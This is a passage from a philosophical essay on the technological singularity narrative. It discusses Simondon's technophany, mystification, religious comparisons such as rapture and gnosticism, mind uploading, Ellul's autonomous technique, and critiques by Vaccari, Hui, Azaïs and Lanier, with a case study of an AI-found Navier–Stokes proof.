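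A weaker argument than Vaccari's is still useful. The singularity narrative describes machines symbolically and leaves out how they work and their history, and some people may accept it in place of an explanation. This is more likely when companies withhold the explanation.

### Veil or bridge?

The philosopher Yuk Hui is more hopeful about technophany. In *Apropos Technophany* (2024), he regards it as central to Simondon's project of bringing technology back into culture. He grants that technophanies have become more or less ordinary marketing for the technology industry as technology, art and design have converged since the second half of the twentieth century. But he denies that the concept amounts to publicity. He returns to Eliade, hoping to recover its task, which is to occupy the "no man's land" between technicity and the sacred.

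That phrase comes from the end of Simondon's course. Alioui explains that Simondon is thinking of striking actions that arouse scandal or admiration because a society has no settled norms for them. Simondon hoped that new shared norms could develop in such cases.

The two readings conflict over what technophany does to the machine, and on this point the course supports Hui's reading. Vaccari merges technophany with a veil that Simondon discusses separately, two pages before he introduces technophany, in connection with cryptotechnical objects. Simondon says a new machine must wear this veil or disguise to enter what he calls the citadel of culture, though the veil deceives nobody. He then presents technophany as the way a machine that culture has shut out regains a place, by showing some part of itself.

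Parts of the course also count against an entirely favourable reading. Some motorcyclists fitted flared ends to their exhaust pipes to make the noise carry, and claimed that the flares improved efficiency. Simondon thought the flares had more to do with technophany than with rational engineering. He also distinguishes the technophanies of enthusiasts, which are selective and well defined, from those for the general public, which draw on images older than technology. The writer Jean Cocteau, commenting on a film about nuclear research, compared the neon lamps of radiation counters to dragons' eyes, an image that teaches viewers nothing about radiation.

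Beaubois defines technophany more strictly, requiring that an object symbolize the whole network on which it depends, not just that its machinery be visible. He uses Simondon's example of the telephone. An early set had its own battery and a hand-cranked generator for calling, so two sets and a wire made a complete system. Later sets depended on a central exchange and could do little by themselves. Simondon says that such a telephone exists less and less as an object and more and more as a symbol of the system. The account is attractive, but Beaubois has partly constructed it. In the passages he quotes about networks, Simondon writes of symbols, and he also uses "technophany" for the motorcycle exhaust, which reveals nothing about roads or petrol stations.

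By Beaubois's test, the singularity narrative is a poor technophany. It tends to present AI as a mind or a force, and seldom as one part of a system of chip factories, power stations and people who write and label data. Altman's 2025 post does mention data centres, but as a stage in a process that pays for its own growth. Alioui keeps the word "hierophany" for cultural objects that owe their standing more to sacredness than to technicity, and that name suits the narrative better. (Whether the narrative is religious in any fuller sense is a further matter.)

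Hui's history of decline is also open to doubt, because marketing was part of technophany long before the period he describes. In the 1930s, the designer Raymond Loewy gave the Coldspot refrigerator a latch that people could open with an elbow when their hands were full. According to Beaubois, Loewy wanted the latch to be convenient and to give the sales staff something to talk about. Annual sales rose from 60,000 to 275,000, though the latch was almost certainly not the only reason. The salesman's demonstration advertised the refrigerator and also showed customers how part of it worked.

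Designers have tried to use technophany as the bridge that Hui wants. In *Manufactures Technophaniques*, De Visscher (2018) set out to make people care about where objects come from by inventing manufacturing processes that they could watch, understand and take part in, and that would attract them partly through symbolism. *Techno aesthetics*, a lexicon entry on a related idea of Simondon's, also holds that contemplating technical objects can lead to knowledge of them. Gustave Eiffel's Garabit viaduct is one of Simondon's examples of a successful union of the technical and the beautiful.

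Vaccari himself has reason to accept this possibility. Following the Simondon scholar Andrea Bardin, he holds that human action always has both a technical and a symbolic aspect. If so, nobody can completely separate machines from their symbols. A critic of the singularity can object to a particular symbol because it draws attention away from the machine, but not just because it is a symbol.

### Mystification and three things like it

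Mystification hides an available explanation, and it is easy to confuse with other faults. Suppose a company announces that its translation program "taught itself French", though its engineers know they trained it on millions of sentences that people wrote or translated. The announcement mystifies the program by hiding this training, even if the translations are excellent.

*Hype* exaggerates what a product can do or how soon it will do it. If a company said its translation program would replace every human translator by next spring, that would be hype, and people could check the claim when spring came. Mystification can accompany an accurate claim about performance, so good results do not correct it. Vaccari connects the two when he argues that the singularity narrative protects investment during the low points of the hype cycle, the pattern of inflated hopes followed by disappointment.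 Because the narrative is vague enough to include nearly any new product, the failure of one product does little damage to it.

*Commodity fetishism* is Karl Marx's term, from *Capital* (1867), for how relations between people appear in a market as relations between things. Customers compare the program's price with the prices of other programs and do not see the translators whose work went into it. Explaining how the program works would not change this. Marx thought that market exchange itself produced the illusion, and that it survived a correct theory of value just as the air stayed the same after chemists discovered its component gases. Vaccari also uses the critic Benjamin Noys's term "techno-fetishism", which has a different meaning, closer to the religious one, and describes people treating a material object as if it had divine powers.

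Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford introduced a fourth idea in *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), which studies how people talk about deep learning. Deep learning is the method behind most current AI, in which networks with many layers learn patterns from large amounts of data. Experts and journalists describe these systems as magical or beyond explanation, but also as more accurate than any human. Campolo and Crawford's cases include game-playing programs and an attempt to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They argue that describing a system in both ways gives it authority over people while shielding its makers from responsibility. The company would be doing this if it said that nobody knows how its program judges an applicant's French, but that its judgement is always right.

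Enchanted determinism differs from mystification in that it begins with a real gap in knowledge. Mystification hides something that somebody knows, so a company can end it by publishing what it knows about a system. When nobody understands the system, Campolo and Crawford's argument is a reason to ask who decided to rely on it anyway and who will answer for its mistakes.

People can repeat a mystifying story because they believe it, so none of this requires deliberate deception. Vaccari sometimes suggests that there is deception, as when he adopts the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's view that modern myths are manufactured and applies it to Silicon Valley. Companies do profit from talk of the singularity, but I. J. Good had no AI company to promote when he described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

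### The Navier–Stokes announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer to whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call such a blow-up a singularity, but it is unrelated to the technological singularity. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blow-up can happen. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), and a computer had checked it.

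The two numbers are real measurements that also stand for the power of the whole machine, rather like the dials on Simondon's dashboard. If all the agents ran the whole time, their combined running time was 880,000 hours, or about a century. But a person who knows only the numbers doesn't know how the proof works, what earlier mathematics it builds on, or exactly what it proves.

The proof concerns a fluid under a smooth outside force, which makes it a narrower result than showing that fluids can blow up by themselves. The force does not disqualify the proof, because the official statement of the problem, written by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, allows one in a proof of blow-up. Mathematicians had been working on forced blow-up for some time. In 2023, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa constructed an example for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, although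 their force was less smooth than the prize requires. The agents were therefore not the first to try this kind of approach, though the earlier work does not show where the agents' method came from.

Live Science and KDnuggets report in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

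The announcement was therefore at most a partial mystification. The credit in the headline figures went to a number of agents, and not to the people who had defined the problem and developed this area of mathematics, or to whoever at OpenAI set the agents to work on it. But within the month reporters were discussing who deserved credit, and the proof was public. The computer check shows whether each step follows from the ones before, but establishing who first had the idea requires messages, logs and people's memories.

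If Buckmaster is right, a fuller account makes the machine's part look smaller in one respect, because the agents carried out an approach that others had found. They would still have produced a complete proof in less than four days. If OpenAI is right, the agents also found the approach, and their part was as large as the headline implied.

AI's role in the subject did not shrink afterwards. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). The simplest version of the September headline would have led people to expect this result. The proof has two named human authors, who relied heavily on AI.

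The September proof arrived quickly and is correct, so it can count towards Clark's claim that AI is speeding up science, whoever first thought of the method. Using it as evidence that machines can now do such work without people would require knowing where the method came from.

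## Transcendence and the comparison with religion

In Kurzweil's version of the singularity, people outlive their bodies, and intelligence spreads until it fills the universe. Critics have long compared this ending with religious hopes, often calling the singularity "the rapture for nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that in the rapture, Christ will lift his followers into the sky. The joke combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. *Resemblance* means the religious and technological stories share a structure, which anyone can check by comparing texts. *Descent* means one story came from the other, which requires historical evidence about what people read and believed. *Function* means the singularity narrative does for its believers what religion does, such as easing the fear of death, which requires evidence about the believers.

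### Resemblance

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the fullest case for resemblance in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular-science books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian texts, such as 4 Ezra and Revelation, that announce God's coming defeat of evil. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarizes the four features he found in both. In the ancient texts, the world is divided between good and evil, the righteous suffer, God founds a kingdom free of evil, and people enter it in glorified bodies. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, the division is between mind and body, and people suffer because they learn slowly and die. Computers then create a new world, which people enter by *uploading*, or transferring their minds to machines, and the dead return as simulations.

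The match is close for these two authors, but Geraci (2010) notes exceptions in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Neither Good's argument for an intelligence explosion nor Clark's definition of the singularity requires new bodies or a resurrection. The resemblance to religion therefore holds for some singularity narratives but hardly applies to the hypothesis itself.

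In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012) compares Kurzweil with the modern evangelical writer Hal Lindsey. Both expect the world to change within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. Lindsey's stages run from the rapture through seven years of tribulation and a thousand years of peace to a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil's run from faster computers through uploading and the singularity to an intelligent universe. They disagree about the cause. Lindsey expects God to rescue believers from a world that technology has made more dangerous, while Kurzweil expects people to build the technology that starts the change, with a godlike intelligence appearing only at the end.

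The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (2017), in *Le mythe de la Singularité*, prefers a comparison with gnosticism, a family of religious movements from the first centuries AD. Many gnostics believed that a lesser god had botched the material world and that secret knowledge could free the spirit trapped in the body. Ganascia finds a similar discontent with nature, separation of mind from matter and expectation of a complete break in time among believers in the singularity. Unlike Geraci's comparison, his accounts for Kurzweil's expectation that knowledge will save people, with no judgement of how they have lived.

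Deprez, in *Is transhumanism a form of gnosis?*, compares transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, with the philosopher Hans Jonas's account of gnosticism. He concludes that transhumanism is religious in kind but hard to call gnostic. He suggests "neo-Joachism" instead, after Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Spirit. This label suits Kurzweil better in one respect, because Kurzweil wants to make matter think, while the gnostics wanted to escape from it. Martinjak (2025), in *Cybergnosis*, keeps the gnostic label for digital culture by treating gnosticism as a universal human longing for transcendent knowledge. A definition that broad would also cover much of philosophy, so it does little to explain the singularity.

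### Descent

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that modern technological ambitions descend from Christian ones. According to Noble, early Christians mostly thought that the practical arts had nothing to do with salvation. From the ninth century, some thinkers began to see them as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Joachim's scheme of ages gave this work a place in a timetable, and Francis Bacon later hoped that science would restore Adam's command over nature. Noble traces this hope through nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. His best evidence is what scientists and engineers wrote about their religious aims. But most engineers in a Christian society were Christians, whatever they built. To show that faith shaped the machines, a historian would need to find projects that less religious engineers would have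 turned down.

The evidence is better for some individual authors. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described evolution as moving from matter to life to mind and ending in a union with God, which he called the Omega Point. The physicist Frank Tipler openly adopted the Omega Point in the 1990s. Kurzweil's six epochs of evolution also begin with matter, life and mind and end with a universe that wakes up, though he does not say where he got the scheme. Campa (2018), in *Il culto della singolarità*, sees the singularity as one in a series of Western attempts to replace traditional religion with a new cult compatible with science.

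Geraci uses Japan as a comparison. In Shinto, rocks, trees and manufactured things can have sacred power, and in the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests sometimes performed rites when a factory installed its first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha. Geraci says Japanese writers welcomed robots into ordinary life without a story about leaving the body behind. This is some evidence that religious background affects which stories people tell about machines. But Japan and the United States also differed in their industries, labour markets and popular fiction, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences from those of religion.

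The German philosopher Karl Löwith had already argued that the whole modern idea of progress descends from religion. His *Meaning in History* (1949) presents modern philosophies of history as secularized *eschatology*, the doctrine of the last things, such as the Last Judgement. For Löwith, the belief that history moves in "an irreversible direction toward a future goal" is Jewish and Christian in origin. Hegel and other philosophers kept the direction and the goal but replaced God's providence with reason. Kassar (2023) stresses in *Les présupposés théologiques de la conscience historique moderne* that this makes the modern view of history fragile, because it depends on theological ideas that many of its supporters have given up.

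Hans Blumenberg rejected this account in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1985; German original 1966). He argued that in eschatology God ends history from outside, whereas progress happens within history and depends on what people choose and do. He traced the idea of progress to more modest beginnings, such as astronomy, in which each generation added to the observations of the last. He also thought that Christian eschatology had collapsed long before anyone could secularize it. Weidner (2019), in *Transitions, Thresholds, Traditions*, notes the irony that Blumenberg replaced Löwith's sweeping story with another, in which the modern age is the second overcoming of gnosticism. If Blumenberg and Ganascia are both right, believers in the singularity have revived the gnostic outlook that modern thought began by overcoming.

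Blumenberg used the term *reoccupation* to explain why some theories of progress sound so much like theology. Fernández (2021), in *Blumenberg, Worldmaking, and Belatedness*, describes reoccupation as the development of new answers to questions left over from an earlier age. Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole was for, and modern thinkers stretched the idea of progress to provide an answer. Detlaf, in *Karl Löwith’s secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg’s critique*, defends Löwith against Blumenberg's charge that he treats one unchanging idea as the hidden content of different ages. Neither philosopher's account fully fits Joseph Priestley, the eighteenth-century chemist and minister, who saw scientific progress as part of God's plan rather than a replacement for it.

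Kurzweil's work is a good example of reoccupation. His curves of computing power are a claim about progress in Blumenberg's sense, because people design and pay for every chip on them. But he also writes of "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". The question of what the universe is for doesn't arise from the data on chips, and Kurzweil could drop his answer without changing any of his forecasts about computers. Vinge's event horizon is closer to eschatology, since it ends history as people have known it, but the break still comes from machines that people build.

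### Hui's argument that eschatology explains nothing about AI

Hui (2023), in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, draws on both sides of this debate. He accepts Löwith's point that modern people inherited a habit of looking for the end of history, and he sees it in talk of both robot revolt and salvation by technology. He also accepts Blumenberg's warning that tracing something new back to theology can hide what is new about it. Hui concludes that the "eschatological imaginary" hides the novelty of AI. Linking the singularity with theology, he writes, adds nothing to our understanding of AI or its future. He would rather study how present-day machines use feedback.

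This argument is right about the machines, since studying the Book of Revelation doesn't explain how a language model predicts the next word. It also applies to critics. Vaccari writes of a "church" of believers with a creation myth and a "Godhead of technology", but these comparisons explain no more about how engineers develop machines than Kurzweil's epochs do. If the singularity narrative draws attention away from technical objects, a long discussion of its theology can do the same.

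The comparison may still explain why people talk about AI as they do, and Hui uses it for that purpose. But he also calls the singularity a myth that is harmful "when presented as the near future". This judgement is partly about the forecast, and neither Löwith nor Blumenberg can support it. It depends on Hui's view in 2023 that machines could deal with the form of language but not yet its content.

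### Function, and the charge of fideism

In "Software Immortals" (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot calls the belief that future computers will bring people back as software a form of technological supernaturalism. She explains its appeal with terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the fear of death by holding on to beliefs that promise some kind of survival. This explanation is plausible for people who hope to upload their minds, but it explains much less about those who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, since that forecast offers them no comfort. The theory is also in some doubt because Many Labs 4, a replication attempt across 21 laboratories, failed to reproduce one of its classic results.

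Vaccari is more interested in power. He uses "theology" partly in the sense of the jurist Carl Schmitt, for the stories by which people justify who should be in charge. In his view, the idea of the singularity casts the entrepreneur as the driving force of history and encourages "hopeful passivity" in everyone else. Geraci argues that religious promises in popular-science books give governments and investors reasons to fund robotics, whether or not the promises come true. Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in 2008, is some evidence that the ideas had commercial value, although it mainly offered courses and advice to business people. Its customers need not have had faith in the singularity, and sociologists would have to ask them to find out whether they did.

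Also in 2012, the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors argued that belief in the singularity is *fideism*, belief based on faith instead of reason. They compared it with belief in miracles, which also concerns weighty, unseen events distant in time. A strict rationalist believes in such an event only if it follows by valid steps from premises that are certain, while an empiricist accepts good but inconclusive evidence. The three argued that the case for the singularity meets neither standard.

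They mainly criticized the philosopher David Chalmers's premise that human-level AI will eventually exist unless something prevents it. They replied that human minds might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can. Because nobody has ruled this out, the premise is uncertain, and so is any conclusion that depends on it.

Defenders of the forecast answered in the same volume. Michael Anissimov objected that cognitive science gives little reason to think that brains exceed ordinary computation, and that people had wrongly claimed a special status for humanity before. Vinge replied that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He also pointed out that the singularity will remain distant until it happens, which is true of any predicted event.

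Vinge and Anissimov have the stronger argument, because a forecast can be uncertain and still rest on evidence, as earthquake forecasts do. The evidence has also changed. Bringsjord and his co-authors proposed testing whether a computer could write a program for a simple function described in mathematical notation, which language models now do routinely. Such results do not show that an intelligence explosion will happen, but someone who believes in one because of them is not relying on faith alone. The charge of fideism remains fair against anyone who would have been just as confident without them. Vinge welcomed some faith among entrepreneurs, since without it there would be fewer inventions as well as fewer failures.

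### Uploading and two kinds of memory

Uploading is the part of the narrative closest to a religious promise. Vaccari objects to it by citing Simondon's comparison of human and machine memory. A film or magnetic tape can record a pile of sand as faithfully as a face, and it keeps details that a person would lose. But what it has recorded does not change how it records the next thing. Simondon argues that a living being's past experience becomes part of how it takes in new experience, which he describes as content becoming code. Someone who has learned Russian, for example, hears words where they once heard only noise.

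Vaccari infers that nobody could "download" a mind into a machine, because mental life comes from particular bodily structures. These structures depend on one another, much as the parts of a concrete technical object do, which limits how far anyone can replace them.

A defender of uploading can accept Simondon's distinction between a tape and a memory. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 report on whole brain emulation describes scanning a brain in enough detail to simulate the features that matter to how it works, including how its connections change with experience, rather than extracting memories and storing them like recordings. Although the computer would store numbers as passively as a tape does, the simulated brain would learn. Artificial neural networks already do something similar in training, when each example slightly alters the connections that process the next one. Simondon's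 distinction is accurate for the recording machines of 1958, but it does not by itself rule out a machine that remembers as people do.

Vaccari can still argue that minds need bodies. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, and he could say that a simulated brain likewise produces no mental life. The defender will answer that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that remembering is more like calculating than like raining. Facts about tape cannot settle this disagreement. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen also holds that minds need bodies, but he thinks a person might survive if engineers replaced body parts one by one with electronic ones that maintained the person's interactions with the world.

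Proudfoot's objection would apply even to a perfect simulation. If engineers made two uploads of Anna, each would have an equal claim to be her, but they could not both be Anna, because they are two individuals and she was one. If neither is Anna, then a single upload would not have been Anna either, because the existence of a second copy could hardly determine whether the first is Anna. Some defenders reply, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, that strict identity is not what matters in survival. They may be right, but Kurzweil promised people that they themselves would live on. An intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the answer, since machines could design better machines whether or not people can survive by being uploaded.

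### From "religious" to "false"

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a *genetic fallacy*. In 1931, the physicist and Catholic priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis, but its resemblance to Genesis was not evidence for or against it. The 1965 discovery of radiation left over from the early universe persuaded most astronomers that Lemaître had been broadly right.

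The more careful critics of the singularity avoid this fallacy. Proudfoot says that her explanation of the belief does not make the singularity hypothesis false, Geraci leaves its accuracy open, and Bringsjord and his co-authors deny that they have shown it will not happen. In *AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly calls the idea of a superhuman AI takeover "more akin to a religious belief" because he claims that five assumptions behind it lack evidence, so better evidence would weaken his reason for using the label.

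Others use the comparison mainly as a reproach. John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a technology think tank, observed in 2015 that such analogies are common and seem pejorative. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) describes the singularity as a fusion of religion and love of technology and associates it with "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". His stronger argument, that technology companies have shown little sign of sharing their gains with everyone, does not depend on the comparison with religion. Leroux and Larivée's *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (February 2026) calls the forecast's advocates "messiahs" who, like pseudoscientists, use scientific language to make their predictions look true. This charge is a reason to check the science behind the forecast, and the forecast should be judged on the result.

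Some defenders answer by separating the forecast from the hope of salvation. Bostrom largely avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014) because of its religious and utopian associations. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, agrees that the singularity is not itself a religion but considers it compatible with religious views, so a resemblance to religion would hardly be an objection for him.

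The origin of a belief matters when it affects how far we should trust the people who hold it. If a culture has taught people in every generation to expect the end of the age, the fact that many expect it now is weak evidence that it is coming. This is a reason to give little weight to enthusiasm, including that of company founders, and more to mechanisms and measurements.

Religious history also shows the risk of predicting dates. Lindsey took a saying of Jesus to mean that the end could come within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948, a period that ended in 1988. Cole-Turner observes that when such a date passes, believers usually revise the prediction and keep the faith. According to Vaccari, a skilful prophet avoids dates so early that events soon refute them and dates so late that the audience won't live to enjoy the benefits. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala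 tested similar suspicions on 95 predictions about AI. The most common forecast put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when the forecaster was writing, but they did not find that forecasters tended to choose dates just within their own lifetimes.

If the predicted date always stays twenty years ahead, the prediction is unfalsifiable in practice, even though each separate version of it can fail. Kurzweil, however, has kept to 2029, so people will be able to say in 2030 whether he was right, provided they can agree on what counts as human-level AI. Other parts of the narrative, such as Vinge's "symptoms", are too vague to be proved wrong in this way.

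The wish to be rescued by the singularity can do harm before its predicted date. Vaccari quotes Zoltan Istvan, who ran for US president as a transhumanist and wrote that damage to the Earth matters less than humanity's progress towards a transhuman age. Istvan expected much intelligent life to move into microprocessors before the end of the century. Someone who believes this has a reason to tolerate environmental damage now. The damage will remain if the forecast is wrong, and even if it is right, billions of people will have to live on the planet in the meantime.

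## Autonomy and the claim that progress is inevitable

Istvan called life in microprocessors the "obvious destiny" of the human species. People can believe in such a destiny without religious hope if they think that technology develops under its own power and that nobody can stop it. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant lay theologian, gave the classic account of technology as a system that drives itself in *The Technological Society* (1954). He dreaded this system and wrote the book to warn readers that it had already escaped their control.

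### Ellul's technological system

Ellul used *technique* to mean the search for the most efficient means in every field, so the term covers filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as machines. Vaccari lists five features that Ellul found in technique.

*Automatism* means that efficiency more or less determines which method people choose. Once one supermarket chain finds that cashiers work faster with barcode scanners than by typing in prices, the managers of other chains have little left to decide. *Self-augmentation* means that technique grows by solving problems it has caused. Cars caused traffic jams, engineers responded with traffic lights, and cities then bought computers to coordinate the lights. Ellul thought this growth tended to be geometric, an idea close to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

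*Monism* means that techniques form a single whole, so nobody can keep the good ones and drop the bad. Ellul's example is the police, whose methods of catching criminals work best if officers watch everybody. *Universalism* means that technique spreads to every country and every part of life. Running coaches in Kenya and Norway now plan training around the same measurements of pace and heart rate. *Autonomy* means that technique sets its own standards, and morality and politics have to adjust to them. A hospital that buys software to schedule its nurses may soon judge the nurses by whatever the software counts.

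Ellul did not think that machines have a will. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, Azaïs applies Ellul's ideas to AI and compares the system's autonomy to that of a moving train, which is hard to stop or steer. He also quotes Ellul's later admission that no technology can develop outside a particular economic, political and intellectual context. This is much weaker than Ellul's 1954 claim that people necessarily use every technique as soon as it is available.

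The history of supersonic travel contradicts the stronger statement. Airlines flew passengers at twice the speed of sound in Concorde from 1976 to 2003, and none has done so since. Ellul could reply that Concorde burned too much fuel per passenger, so automatism favoured slower aircraft. But Concorde was the most efficient aircraft for saving passengers' time, and people have to decide whether to count time or fuel before they can say which aircraft is more efficient. They don't decide freely, however, because an airline that ignored its fuel bill would go bankrupt.

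### Technology as part of nature

Ellul regarded technique as artificial and opposed to nature. Vaccari uses the term *neosubstantivism* for a newer view that keeps Ellul's idea that technology drives its own development, but treats technology as part of nature or the cosmos. Proponents of this view often welcome technology's advance, and they hold that resisting it makes no more sense than resisting evolution.

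Kurzweil describes exponential growth as a feature of "any evolutionary process", with technology as a primary example. He also says that evolution produces ever greater order. Most biologists would disagree, since natural selection has no such aim and many species have become simpler, such as tapeworms, which have lost their guts. Even if living things had followed a rising curve for billions of years, that would not show that engineers must continue it.

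Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, presents technology as autonomous in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He uses the word *technium* for the global network of machines and systems, which he calls the seventh kingdom of nature. Kelly thinks that because the technium grew out of the human mind, which grew out of life, which grew out of self-organizing chemistry, it shares their tendency to generate momentum of its own. By its "wants" he means tendencies rather than conscious wishes. Vaccari sees the technium as Ellul's concept of technique under a new name, without Ellul's warning. Vaccari discusses Kelly alongside Kurzweil, but Kelly has criticized the idea of a superhuman AI takeover, so a person can believe that technology develops by its own momentum without expecting a singularity.

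Kelly's best evidence is simultaneous invention. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each submitted papers for a telephone to the US Patent Office. People would still have had telephones if Bell had not filed that day. The two filings coincided because both men knew the same science and had been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted. When many inventors have the same parts, knowledge and likely customers, several of them will probably find the same solution. These shared conditions make some inventions very likely at a particular time, but they do not require a technium, and they are no basis for predicting where technology will be in a century.

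### Who decides, and who takes the credit

Vaccari thinks that neosubstantivism serves investors and hides the people who make decisions. He first argues that the story presents human activity as a natural process, then extends this argument from machines to markets. He quotes Michael Rothschild's book *Bionomics*, which describes capitalism as an unplanned living ecosystem that "just happened". According to Vaccari, Kurzweil continues a tradition that goes back to eighteenth-century economists, who compared the market to a self-regulating machine and wanted governments to leave it alone.

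The argument also depends on people leaving alone whatever they regard as natural, but people build dams to control natural floods, and farmers have redirected evolution for thousands of years by breeding animals. To discourage interference, the story must also present the process as unstoppable, or as one that will turn out well if left alone. Kurzweil comes close to saying both. Vaccari points out that promising unlimited growth also removes a reason to ask who should have less and who should have more.

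Vaccari then says that a small group of powerful people, mostly men, in fact manage innovation and own its results. This is hard to dispute for AI, since only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. He concludes that the story benefits these people by making their choices look natural. He may be right, but that wouldn't make the story false. The claim that progress is inevitable is also awkward for a company to make to investors, because if superintelligence will arrive whoever builds it, they need another reason to back that company over its rivals.

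The conclusion must also account for the fame of the people who make the decisions, because the story that presents technology as unstoppable also presents entrepreneurs as heroes. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron had noticed this in "The Californian Ideology" (1995), which described Silicon Valley's outlook as a contradictory mix of technological determinism and libertarian individualism. Vaccari explains how the two fit together. If technology follows its own path and causes every other change in society, then the person who brings it to market is at the centre of history, as what he calls its "unmoved mover".

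This explanation makes the view less contradictory than it looks. A founder might have no power over whether a technology arrives, but considerable power over when it does and who owns it. Bell's patent determined who would grow rich from telephones, even though he did not decide whether they would exist. A consistent believer in inevitability should therefore give founders little credit for a technology's benefits, since other people would have delivered them soon afterwards. The view becomes unfair when its supporters credit the founder with the benefits but blame progress for the harm. Vaccari notes that advertisements also take an instrumentalist view of the customer as a free individual using a neutral tool, which makes it easy to blame the customer for misuse.

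### Three diagnoses and their remedies

Critics of the singularity narrative disagree about whether technology is autonomous. Azaïs accepts that it is. In his view, people lost control of technology as a whole long ago, without any machine becoming conscious, and have adapted their lives to it. He argues that those who hope for or fear the singularity distort this condition by placing the loss of control in the future and attributing it to an imaginary mind. His examples include trading programs, which trade on their own forecasts and so help produce the market they predict.

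Following Ellul, Azaïs argues that frightening stories about technology make real technology easier to accept, because it looks harmless beside the monsters of science fiction. Someone on guard against a robot uprising may not object when a welfare office uses a statistical score to decide a claim. He finds the same fantasy in an open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and many AI researchers called for a six-month pause in AI development. But the letter also described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race", an ordinary claim about companies that does not depend on any myth.

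Azaïs wants people to *desacralize* technology, or stop treating it as sacred. Ellul had argued that technique stripped the world of sacred things and that people, unable to live without them, then treated technique itself as sacred. Azaïs has little faith in regulation or in research on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) because he thinks both only help AI fit into society. He leaves open what desacralizing would involve in practice.

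Azaïs's remedy does not fit the image of the train, which would not slow down if its passengers stopped worshipping it. He can answer that people gave technology its power by believing it was all-powerful, as Ellul also said. But a system that depends on belief is less autonomous than Azaïs claims, and if it depends on something else, such as money or military rivalry, a change of belief may not be enough.

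Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, denies that AI is autonomous. In "There Is No A.I." (2023), an essay in *The New Yorker*, he describes language models as a form of collaboration among the people who wrote their training text, and recommends thinking of AI as a tool rather than a creature. He proposes *data dignity*, under which companies would trace a model's output to the people whose work influenced it most, and could then credit or pay them. This would be difficult because training mixes the work of millions of people, but it would make the human contribution visible.

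Lanier is right that people made these systems, but people can make something that none of them controls. For example, the drivers in a traffic jam all chose to be on the road, but none of them can clear it. So calling a machine a tool does not settle whether anyone can stop its development.

Simondon's followers take a position between those of Azaïs and Lanier. They accept that machines have internal constraints that people cannot remove at will, but they deny that these constraints lead to a fixed endpoint. Vaccari wants people to design technical systems collectively, so that the systems serve more than the interests of a few industries. In a passage that he quotes, Simondon asks for machines that remain open to improvement and to people's participation, instead of serving only as things to sell and own. Vaccari concedes that Simondon was too optimistic, because this programme needs strong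 public institutions, which he thinks free markets weaken.

These critiques differ in practice, for example when a welfare office plans to buy a language model to sort benefit claims. Lanier would ask whose writing and past decisions the model was built on, and whether those people should be paid. A follower of Simondon would want clerks and claimants to be able to inspect the system and change it. Azaïs would ask whether the office should turn a person's circumstances into data for a machine at all. Even a transparent system with well-paid contributors would not satisfy him.

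### Cosmotechnics and the case for several futures

Yuk Hui objects mainly to the idea that technology has only one possible future. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui (2017) presents the problem as an antinomy, Kant's term for a pair of opposed claims that both seem well founded. The thesis is that technology is universal among humans, because people everywhere use tools to extend their bodies and store their memories. The antithesis is that it is not, because each culture's picture of the cosmos makes some techniques possible and limits others.

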